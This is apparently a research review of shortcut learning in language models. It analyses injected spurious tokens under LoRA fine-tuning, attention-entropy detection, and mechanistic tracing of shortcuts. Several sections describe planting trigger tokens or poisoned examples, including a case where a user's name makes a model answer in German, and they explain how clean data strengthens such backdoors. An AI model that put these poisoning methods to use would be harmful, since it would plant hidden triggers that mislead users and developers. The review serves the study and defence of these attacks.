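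The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and object only to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. Eisenstein's distinction seems more useful for predicting where a model will fail, because a preference for pizza can easily change from one dataset to the next. But applying it requires knowing the task, just as choosing spurious tokens by entropy required a judgement about meaning.

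The word "not" in a hypothesis is a well-known predictor of the contradiction label, but it also changes what the sentence means. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes such words from features that are irrelevant to the label and argues that a model should not simply ignore them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that removing correlations between words and labels would stop models from relying on shortcuts. In their toy training set, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this we would have to balance pairs as well, but in this dataset the pairs carry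 all the information, so nothing would be left to learn. The same happens in any dataset if we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume so. A dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would remove that default. This is a good argument against balancing everything, but it doesn't justify keeping "cat" as a sign of contradiction. They also say that partial balancing can help.

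### Shortcuts attached to concepts

Another limitation of balancing individual words is that a model can extend a shortcut to words that were not part of it, because words with related meanings tend to have similar embedding vectors after training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, illustrate this with restaurant reviews in which most mentions of food are positive. A model trained on them labels a complaint about an "overdressed" Thai steak as positive, although "Thai steak" never appeared in training. A network with one-hot inputs could not make this mistake, because nothing connects the vector for an unseen word to the others.

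One way to measure how a concept biases a classifier is to compare accuracy on texts with and without the concept, separately for positive and negative texts, and subtract one difference from the other. Zero means no bias, and a positive score means that the concept pushes predictions towards the positive label. A small BERT-style model trained on the ordinary IMDB reviews scored 12.1 for music, which reviewers mostly mention favourably. On a set of restaurant reviews, the score for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9 when researchers removed the negative reviews that mentioned food. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, showed similar patterns.

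Zhou and colleagues then masked the ten words most strongly associated with each concept. Across eight concepts, the average bias fell only from 4.9 to 4.4. When they instead used ChatGPT to write extra examples that balanced the labels, it fell to 2.7. They conclude that a concept shortcut is more than a few word shortcuts. That is plausible, but a concept like food has hundreds of words, so shortcuts based on the unmasked words could also explain much of the remaining bias.

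### Whether larger models rely less on such cues

Early results suggested that scale would reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested models on sentence pairs with high word overlap. Their score was accuracy on pairs where the overlap shortcut works minus accuracy on pairs where it fails, so a model that relied on the shortcut completely would score 100.

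| Task and model | Base, 1 pass | Base, 6 passes | Large, 1 pass | Large, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 93.7 | 18.5 | 63.5 | 14.6 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 89.7 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 4.2 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 84.4 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA | 71.8 | 54.4 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| Answerable questions, ELECTRA | 37.1 | 35.9 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

On inference, larger models and longer fine-tuning both helped, as Tu and colleagues also found. On paraphrases, size made little consistent difference. A low score can also come from a model that has stopped following the shortcut without learning much in its place. After six passes, for example, BERT base was right on 62.0% of the pairs where the shortcut works and 43.5% of those where it fails, an average barely better than guessing. RoBERTa large averaged 96%. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that size helped on HANS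 only past a threshold, with no gain between the tiny and medium versions of BERT.

These models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and tests on much larger ones give less reason to expect scale to solve the problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models still rely on links between sentence structure and subject area, though it did not test reasoning models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) includes an instruction-following task with a strong planted correlation, on which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31% after ordinary fine-tuning and a 3-billion-parameter one scored 34%.

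Unplanned correlations also affect commercial chatbots. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search for such failures found unwarranted contradictions in 52% of its final outputs for Haiku, 39% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. It found unnecessary computer code in 28%, 15% and 32%, respectively, so larger models did not consistently do better. These are not rates in normal use, because the search looks for failures. Companies also keep their training data private, so it is hard to confirm that a correlation in the data caused any particular failure.

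The most direct recent test on inference is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They deleted every noun from the inputs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. They compared MNLI with ANLI, for which annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, leaving fewer cues. Some of their results:

| Model | Kept on MNLI | Kept on ANLI |
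|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 68% | 14% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% |

The two OLMo models had the same training data. The larger one was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI examples, but both kept almost the same share on MNLI without nouns.

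The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. When function words were removed, including cues such as "not", the advantage reversed. These results are good evidence that the cues remain when nouns are deleted and that models of all sizes can use them. They are weaker evidence about intact sentences, because a model that relies on "not" when the nouns are missing may give it little weight when they are present.

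Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may reduce the dependence on cues, but this is one model tested on 400 examples per task, and its scores lack the correction for answer bias that most of the others received. That correction can be large, as it raised DeepSeek's result on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

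## One injected token in LoRA fine-tuning

A word such as "cat" in SNLI only weakly predicts an example's label, so it is hard to measure how much a fine-tuned model relies on it. Mateos Salles and colleagues avoided this problem by adding dates, country names or HTML tags to the texts of one class and fine-tuning models on them with LoRA. They conclude that a single token per text can determine a model's answers, and that the LoRA rank changes how strongly it does so. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second depends on the difference between two accuracies, and that difference can shrink while the model relies on the token as much as before.

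### What the researchers injected

The paper defines spurious tokens by entropy, requiring H(y | s) ≪ H(y | t) for every token s in the spurious set and every token t outside it. This definition doesn't distinguish mild contamination from severe. Only one class receives dates in these experiments, so a date leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about the label whether a quarter of that class's texts contain one or all of them do.

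Mateos Salles and colleagues varied the following settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Model | Snowflake Arctic Embed (22 and 335 million parameters), OpenELM (270 million and 3 billion), Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) |
| Dataset | IMDB film reviews (2 classes), financial statements (3), CommonSenseQA questions (5), Bias in Bios biographies (28) |
| LoRA rank | 1, 16, 32, 64 |
| Share of one class that receives tokens | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% |
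| Amount per text | One token, or 5% or 10% of the text's length |
| Position | Beginning, end or random |

"One token" is a loose description, because most tokenisers would split a date such as 2014-09-25 into several tokens, and an HTML tag often comes with a closing tag elsewhere in the text.

The program also varied the date from text to text, drawing at random from about 73,000 possible dates between 1900 and 2100. Few of these can have occurred often enough for a model to learn them one by one, so the models must have learned to recognise dates in general, which a network with one-hot inputs could not do. Using a single fixed date, or a pool of 50 or 100, gave similar results.

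### When every review of one class has a date

In the main demonstration, Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted a date at a random position in every training review of one class and used a LoRA rank of 64. At test time, they added a date to all 25,000 reviews, both positive and negative.

| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No injected dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
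| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

Half of the test reviews belong to each class, so in the second row the model must have assigned at least 12,186 of the 12,500 class 1 reviews (97%) to class 0. The same calculation gives 96% for the third row, so the date almost always outweighed the review's text.

If every example of one class contains a date and no other example does, a rule that checks only for a date makes no errors on the training data, so these models did not need to learn anything else to fit it. The data also contain no dated reviews of the other class, so they don't show which feature should determine the label when the date and the rest of the review conflict.

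This reliance on the injected token was not inevitable. Warstadt and colleagues found that when the presence of "the" matched the label in every training example, RoBERTa-base usually followed a linguistic feature instead. Pretraining did not prevent the model from relying on the token in the LoRA case.

### Opposite effects of rank

Most of the other results come from a milder setting, in which only half of the texts in one class contain injected tokens. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested each model on clean texts and on texts with tokens injected as in training. They subtracted the clean accuracy from the accuracy with tokens and treated a large gap as a sign of reliance on the token. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the 335-million-parameter Arctic model on IMDB.

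| Amount | Token type | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Country | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One token | HTML | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One token | Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| 10% of length | Country | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| 10% of length | HTML | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| 10% of length | Date | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

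The gap grew with rank when each text contained one injected country name or HTML tag, but shrank with heavy injection. Mateos Salles and colleagues acknowledge that dates are an exception to the first pattern. The position of the tokens made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that a higher rank makes a model rely more on a sparse token but also makes it more robust to heavy injection, because it has the capacity to use the rest of the text as well.

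### What the gap can measure

Suppose half of the positive reviews contain a date and none of the negative ones do. A rule that uses only the date gets all the negative reviews and half of the positive ones right, so its accuracy is 75%. On reviews without dates, it would label everything negative and score 50%.

The two test sets differ only in the dated half of the positive reviews, which is a quarter of the whole. Let R be the model's recall on positive reviews without a date, meaning the share that it correctly calls positive. Adding a date can raise recall to 100% at most, so

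gap ≤ 0.25 × (1 − R).

Suppose two models both call every dated review positive. If one recognises 20% of undated positive reviews and the other recognises 80%, their gaps are 20 points and 5 points. An attacker could manipulate both equally well, and the gaps differ only because the second model classifies undated reviews better.

A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on the date. A growing gap is more informative, because reading the text better would shrink it. In the experiments with one injected token per text, Mateos Salles and colleagues report that as rank increased, the small Arctic model's accuracy stayed roughly flat on clean texts but rose on texts with the token, which suggests that it relied more on the token at higher ranks.

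Part of the gap would remain even for an ideal learner. Among the undated training reviews, negatives outnumber positives by two to one, because half of the positives have dates. An ideal learner would therefore lean towards "negative" on an ambiguous undated review, which lowers accuracy on clean data, where the classes are balanced.

### Training length

The bound also means that R can't exceed 1 − gap/25, with the gap in points. Each cell below shows the published gap for the 22-million-parameter Arctic model under heavy injection, followed by the highest recall on undated reviews that the gap allows.

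| Training steps | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.14 (19%) | 8.26 (67%) | 7.71 (69%) | 6.97 (72%) |
| 5,000 | 6.95 (72%) | 5.07 (80%) | 4.72 (81%) | 4.26 (83%) |
| 30,000 | 5.27 (79%) | 4.46 (82%) | 4.50 (82%) | 4.34 (83%) |

After 500 steps at rank 1, the model missed at least 81% of undated reviews from the class that received dates, close to the 100% it would miss if it classified reviews only by whether they had a date. All the later results are compatible with a model that follows the date whenever there is one and gradually gets better at classifying undated reviews.

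The benefit of a higher rank also mostly disappears with longer training. The difference between ranks 1 and 64 is 13 points after 500 steps, 2.7 after 5,000 and 0.9 after 30,000. A rank-1 adapter trained for 5,000 steps has nearly the same gap as a rank-64 adapter trained for 500. So in this model, rank seems to affect mainly how fast the adapter learns. Mateos Salles and colleagues describe all their models as trained to convergence, but the rank-1 run had clearly not converged after the 500 steps used in their main comparison.

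A single learning curve could explain both rank effects. The gap would first rise as the model learns to use the injected token, then fall as it learns to use the remaining text. One country name per review is a weak signal, so after a short run at rank 1 the model would still be near the start of this curve, and a higher rank would raise the gap. With 20 country names in a 200-token review, the model would pass the peak sooner, and a higher rank would lower the gap. Results with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, fit this explanation well. With one date per review, the small Arctic model's gap rose from 2.2 points at rank 1 to 6.5 at rank 16, then fell to 5.7 at rank 64. A simple test would be to track the gap throughout a long rank-1 run with one country name per review.

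In an honours thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) attributes the rank effects to capacity instead. An injected token shifts the model's internal vectors in nearly the same direction in every text, so a rank-1 correction is enough to exploit it. Meaning requires more directions, so extra rank mostly improves the model's use of meaning. This agrees with the bound for heavy injection, since the token's influence stays about the same while the use of meaning improves. The explanation is less convincing for light injection, where reliance on the token is supposed to grow with rank even though a single direction already captures it. The rank-1 model's improvement between 500 and 5,000 steps also suggests that capacity was not the main limit.

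### The same bound on other datasets

With K equally weighted classes, one of which has tokens in a share p of its texts, the bound becomes

gap ≤ (p/K) × (1 − R).

At p = 0.5, the largest possible gap is 25 points on IMDB, 16.7 on the financial statements, 10 on CommonSenseQA and 1.8 on Bias in Bios, so the raw gaps are not comparable between datasets. The gaps on Bias in Bios are all about one point or less, but even a gap that small can mean a model is far from immune. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's gap of 1.06 at rank 1 is already 59% of the maximum.

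CommonSenseQA provides the clearest check. Its questions have five answer options, and the small models probably did little better than guessing. Under heavy injection, the three smallest models had gaps between 9.0 and 10.0 points at every rank. (A few gaps exceed 10 points by 0.04, presumably because half of an odd number of questions was rounded up.) A model reaches the maximum gap by always choosing the marked option when the token is present and never choosing it otherwise. This is also the best strategy for a guesser, because half of the questions with that answer carry the token. Among the unmarked questions, that answer is therefore correct for only one in nine, while each alternative is correct for two in nine.

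The Llama models can answer some of the questions, and their gaps are smaller. The 8-billion-parameter model's gap was 3.45 at rank 1 and 2.98 at rank 64. The 3-billion-parameter model's gap fell from 9.88 at rank 1 to 3.45 at rank 16, as would be expected if it had learned to answer the questions somewhere between those ranks but still used the token whenever it appeared.

The evidence that a higher rank improves robustness to heavy injection is also less consistent outside IMDB. The gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 for all six models on IMDB, but for only 8 of the 15 model-dataset combinations on the other datasets.

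A similar image experiment in the thesis shows how misleading the gap can be. Mateos Salles added a patch to pictures from one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder. With patches on 75% of that class, the gap was only 0.3 or 0.4 points. With patches on all of it, the gap jumped to about 10 points, the maximum. The thesis describes the encoder as fairly robust until the whole class is patched. However, an encoder that recognised 95% of the unpatched pictures could have a gap of at most 0.4 points at 75%, even if it followed the patch every time. The unpatched quarter may have been enough to teach the encoder what the class looks like.

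Reliance on the token can be measured directly by adding it to examples of other classes and counting how many predictions change. The main table does this, but only at rank 64 and with every example of one class marked. Mateos Salles and colleagues also did it in a later experiment on cleaning the training text. They added class-linked tokens to 70% of the training texts, so some texts of each class had none. Paraphrasing and grammar correction removed only some of these tokens. When they fine-tuned the small language model DistilBERT at rank 16 on the paraphrased texts, adding the opposite class's token to clean test reviews changed between 62% and 85% of its predictions. So a token can dominate a model's predictions even when many training examples lack it. Repeating this measurement at each rank would show whether a higher rank reduces reliance.

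### Larger models and full fine-tuning

Mateos Salles and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) with heavy date injection in half of the positive reviews. The gap was 12.3 points after 7,500 steps, when hardware limits forced them to stop. The bound implies that the model missed at least 49% of undated positive reviews, so the injection badly hurt its performance on clean text.

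This result is odd for such a large model, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's gap was below 1 point at every rank under the same kind of injection. The odd result comes from a single run, which may have stopped long before the model finished learning. It does show that size doesn't guarantee robustness. But the Llama models' small gaps don't show that they ignored the dates, because a model that follows every date and recognises 96% of undated positive reviews would have a gap of 1 point.

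In their title, Mateos Salles and colleagues warn LoRA users in particular, and in their ICLR 2026 abstract they link greater efficiency to greater vulnerability to heavy injection. However, they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in an appendix, and the results don't support singling out LoRA.

| Model, on IMDB | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
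| Arctic, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

The vulnerability is not specific to LoRA. Full fine-tuning gave a smaller gap than rank-1 LoRA for the three smallest models and a larger gap than any rank of LoRA for the two models with 3 billion parameters. Mateos Salles and colleagues give few details of the full fine-tuning runs, so differences in injection or training settings may explain some of these results.

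### Attention entropy as a warning sign

Mateos Salles and colleagues propose a way to detect the problem from a model's attention weights. If a head gives token i a share aᵢ of its attention, the attention entropy is

H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ.

Attention entropy is 0 bits if all the attention goes to one token and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. A model that concentrates on a date should therefore have low entropy. The paper suggests investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

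Their published examples come from one attention head in the smallest Arctic model:

| LoRA rank | Injection | Dated positive review | Undated negative review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One date | 6.63 bits | 7.58 bits | 87% |
| 1 | 10% of length | 6.90 bits | 7.60 bits | 91% |
| 64 | One date | 7.05 bits | 7.62 bits | 92% |
| 64 | 10% of length | 7.21 bits | 7.65 bits | 94% |

All four ratios are below 95%, but the difference in length between the two reviews could trigger the warning by itself. Every row uses the same positive review, which has about 190 words and punctuation marks, and the same negative review, which has about 310. If a head spread its attention evenly over each review, the entropies would be about 7.6 and 8.3 bits, a ratio of 92%.

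Comparing rows is more informative because it holds the review constant. With one date, the positive review's entropy is 0.42 bits lower at rank 1 than at rank 64, while the negative review's hardly changes. Attention to the dated review was therefore more concentrated at rank 1. A proper test of the method would compare each review with and without its date, over many reviews and heads. Even then, concentrated attention would not prove that the date determined the answer, because the answer depends on what the later layers do with the date.

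### Supervised and preference-based training

Chatbots usually go through more than one kind of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce good example answers. Preference-based methods also use examples of bad answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad.

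*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, by researchers at Scale AI, compares the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted a pattern in the good answers for either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table shows how average accuracy changed when the share of training data with the pattern rose from 10% to 90%.

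| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Maths, all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Document questions, correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Document questions, the good response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

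Planting a date or common words in good answers had little effect on accuracy. This is consistent with the film-review experiments, because here the planted words were in the model's output, not its input. A model could learn to add an unnecessary date to every answer and still answer correctly, so an accuracy score would not reveal the habit. Accuracy fell most when the planted pattern replaced the answer itself, as with "no answer". SFT accuracy on document questions also fell, from 43.9% to 32.0%, when the pattern was that correct answers came from the last 70% of the passage.

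The Scale AI researchers conclude that preference-based methods can be more robust in maths, while SFT does better on questions about documents. The comparison is hard to interpret because SFT ran for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while the other methods ran for one pass at 0.000005 or less. DPO's accuracy changed by no more than 3 points on any of the nine tasks, perhaps because DPO changed the model so little. The researchers also did no training run without the planted pattern, so the results show only the effect of strengthening an existing correlation.

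### Clean data that strengthens the link

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean text can strengthen the effect of a spurious token. They call training examples "poisoned" if they link a trigger, such as a name, to an unwanted trait.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can still pick up traits from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that produced the data. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the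 prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The extra training steps did not cause the effect. Training on the poisoned examples alone for just as long still produced no German, and using twenty times as many of them produced at most 4%. Removing the names from the training data also eliminated the effect.

The explanation is that the poisoned data confound two features, because every example contains both the name and the number task. A model can attribute the trait to either. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which the task is the stronger feature, so attributing the trait to the task requires a smaller change to the model. Clean examples have the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the name alone produces is

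L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model as numbers of extra examples without the trait, where a is the number containing the task and c is the number containing the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 matching clean ones. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions did reduce the German answers to 0%.

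The effect also occurred without a German-speaking teacher. Researchers trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the wrong label, 7. The classifier called 9.8% of patched digits from other classes a 7. The rate rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from the other classes instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

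These results are consistent with the finding of Lovering and colleagues that counterexamples reduce reliance on a spurious feature, though they may seem to conflict with it. A counterexample would contain the trigger without the trait, like a negative review with a date. The clean examples here contain neither, like a negative review without a date, so training on them does not penalize a model for relying on the trigger.

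The film-review experiments already include thousands of undated negative reviews, which may help explain why the date had such a strong effect. Adding more undated reviews of both kinds would probably reduce the gap between the two accuracies, because the model would get better at recognising undated positive reviews. But the date would still perfectly predict a positive review, so the model could be just as easy to manipulate.

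Clarke and colleagues also varied the LoRA rank in the German experiment, using the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. The model learned the trait at every rank from 1 to 64. It also did so with full fine-tuning, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared later in training. The optimiser had a larger effect. With plain gradient descent instead of a version of Adam, the model never answered in German. Their regression doesn't explain this, or why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough for Gemma without any clean data. Apart from the image classifier, they tested only two fairly small models on data built for the purpose.

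Screening training data is difficult in practice because the same examples can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, removing or standardising features that identify each example's source, such as templates and tags, before combining data from several sources.

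## How a spurious token gains influence inside a model

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its answers. A smaller group of studies follows a spurious token through the model, from the vector computed for it, through the attention heads (the separate attention units in each layer), to the label scores. Several also try to weaken the shortcut at one of these steps.

### A neutral word moves next to negative ones

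Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on Amazon product reviews. They filtered the training data so that every review containing "movie" was negative and every review containing "book" was positive. To see how fine-tuning changed the model's representation of a word, they fed the word to the model by itself, averaged the last layer's vectors, and looked for the vocabulary items whose vectors were closest in direction.

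| Word | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | disappointing, flawed, wasted |
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, amazingly |
| Spielberg | spiegel, goldberg, iceberg | exquisite, important, remarkable |
| Canada | Spain, Australia, Italy | hypocrisy, ridiculous, stupid |

The words "Spielberg" and "Canada" come from datasets that Chew and colleagues did not filter. In SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, 92% of the examples containing "Spielberg" are positive. In Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, 94% of the examples containing "Canada" are toxic.

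Their spuriousness score puts a number on the move. Let f* be the probability of a positive label according to a reference model trained on unbiased reviews. If Nᵢ is a word's i-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning and N′ᵢ the i-th nearest afterwards, then

score = (1/100) · Σ |f*(Nᵢ) − f*(N′ᵢ)|, summed over the 100 nearest neighbours.

"Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the biased reviews and 0.09 after training on unbiased ones. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, so the shortcut did not spread to a near-synonym. Zhou and colleagues found that shortcuts can spread to related words, but here the training data still contained positive reviews with "film" after filtering, which probably acted as counterexamples.

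This drift may not be the cause of the shortcut. The last layer's vectors feed directly into the classifier, so words that push the model towards the same label tend to end up close together. If the model has learned to associate "movie" with negative reviews, the word's vector has to be on the negative side.

One of the paper's own experiments supports this caution. Chew and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained only a new classification layer on top, so no vector could move and every spuriousness score was zero. Accuracy was 89.5% on test reviews with the same bias as the training data, but 77.3% on unbiased reviews that contained "movie" or "book". The new layer had apparently learned the shortcut from the words' original vectors. A model can therefore have a shortcut without drift, although drift makes the shortcut stronger.

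The score can also help find spurious tokens that nobody has identified. No unbiased reference model exists in that case, so Chew and colleagues used the possibly biased model itself. In each of three datasets, human annotators judged 50% to 60% of the ten highest-scoring tokens to be spurious. The tokens they confirmed for SST-2 include "not", which matters to a review's meaning, so the true success rate may be lower.

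### From an actor's name to the answer

The vector at the spurious token still has to affect the answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced how it does so in GPT-2. They shortened film reviews to two sentences and planted one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. When about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name, average test accuracy was 77% with the original names but 44% with the name of the actor from the opposite class. At 1%, the models misclassified nearly every review containing the opposite class's actor.

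The effect is surprisingly strong for so few examples, given how slowly Chiang's networks learned rare values. But GPT-2 did not have to learn the names from scratch. Its pretraining text probably also included opinions about these actors, which may have made the links easier to learn. Those opinions were not enough by themselves, since the names had little effect in most runs when each appeared in only about two training reviews.

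To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which runs the model three times:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name and record the difference between the scores of the two labels.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length, and store the output of every attention head and MLP.
3. Run it on the planted name again, but replace one component's output with the stored one. If the score difference changes a lot, that component carries part of the shortcut.

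Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the route backwards by letting the replaced output reach only certain later components. Most of the direct effect came from one head in the last layer and two in the layer before it. The MLPs had little direct effect, but the first one strongly influenced those heads' output. The researchers conclude that early MLPs add information about the actor to the vectors at the name, and that the late heads turn this into evidence for a label. Because GPT-2 is a causal model, the vectors at the name contain no information about what the reviewer wrote afterwards.

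Copying only this route from a run with the planted name into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the change in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest of the effect must come through other routes.

Disabling the heads worked better than one might expect from those percentages. Inserting the wrong actor then lowered accuracy by 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than 1 point. Most of the remaining loss came from negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where accuracy still fell by 11 points. However, the important heads differed between training runs, so anyone using this fix would have to search each model again. Rarer shortcuts also involved more components.

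Eshuijs and colleagues also developed a way to search for spurious tokens without knowing the name. The method finds the attention heads with the largest effect on the label scores and calculates how much each input token contributes through them. On ordinary reviews, it picked out the rating "4/10" as well as real opinion words such as "good". A person still has to decide which tokens are spurious, and a high score for a full stop might just mean that the model has stored a summary of the sentence there.

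The shortcut did not depend on any particular head in another model, Laya, which Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied in *Deneb-Vritra*. Laya has 421 million parameters and answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model scores the option at a marker token placed before it. When the researchers moved every name onto another option's description, a fine-tuned version chose the option with the right name but the wrong description on 67% of 320 questions.

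They then prevented each marker from attending to its option's name in four of the 28 layers, all near the middle. The model now followed the name on only 16% of the questions, and accuracy on unaltered questions went from 90.3% to 90.0%. But disabling any single head lowered the rate of following the name by at most 9 points, and disabling the ten most important heads lowered it from 75% to 67% on question types not used to select them. A head's attention to the names had almost no correlation with its effect (0.01), which is another reason to distrust attention entropy as a warning sign.

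An option's name, unlike a planted actor's name, is normally useful information. With all descriptions deleted and nothing else available, blocking the names reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 84% to 62%.

### Decodable but unused

Even if a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors) can tell whether a text contains a date, the model may not use the date to choose a label. Suppose the date adds a vector u to the representation h₀ of the rest of the text, and the final layer scores the result with weights w. The score is then

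w · (h₀ + u) = w · h₀ + w · u.

If w and u are at right angles, w · u is zero and the date has no effect on the score, even if a probe can easily detect it. A feature that is easy to extract is easier for the model to learn to use, but it affects the score only if the later layers give it weight.

A feature can also influence a model without determining its answer, because other evidence outweighs it. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned another version of Laya on data that included names moved onto the wrong descriptions. This version followed the name on only 11% of the conflicting questions, yet a probe could identify the name just as well as before. When they blocked attention to the descriptions in the same four layers, the rate went back up to 56%. Training had made the model robust on this test by strengthening the route from the descriptions, while leaving the shortcut from the names in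 place.

Replacing names in the training data with neutral strings barely helped, leaving the rate at 52% across all 951 questions. Moving the names onto other descriptions reduced it to 7%. This fits the earlier evidence on counterexamples, since only the moved names contradict the shortcut.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, tries to measure whether a decodable shortcut is likely to do harm. Singh trained one probe for the task label and one for the shortcut, then compared their weight vectors w_c and w_s:

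CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

The name stands for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. A value of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three shortcuts. The first put negative SST-2 sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third was word overlap in MNLI. In the main comparison, 99% of the training examples followed the shortcut. Singh also trained models with a penalty on the alignment between the two directions. The gap in the table is accuracy when the shortcut predicts the label minus accuracy when it is absent or no longer predictive.

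| Shortcut | Model | Gap, no penalty | Accuracy without a working shortcut, no penalty | Same, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 30.2 | 69.6% | 79.6% |
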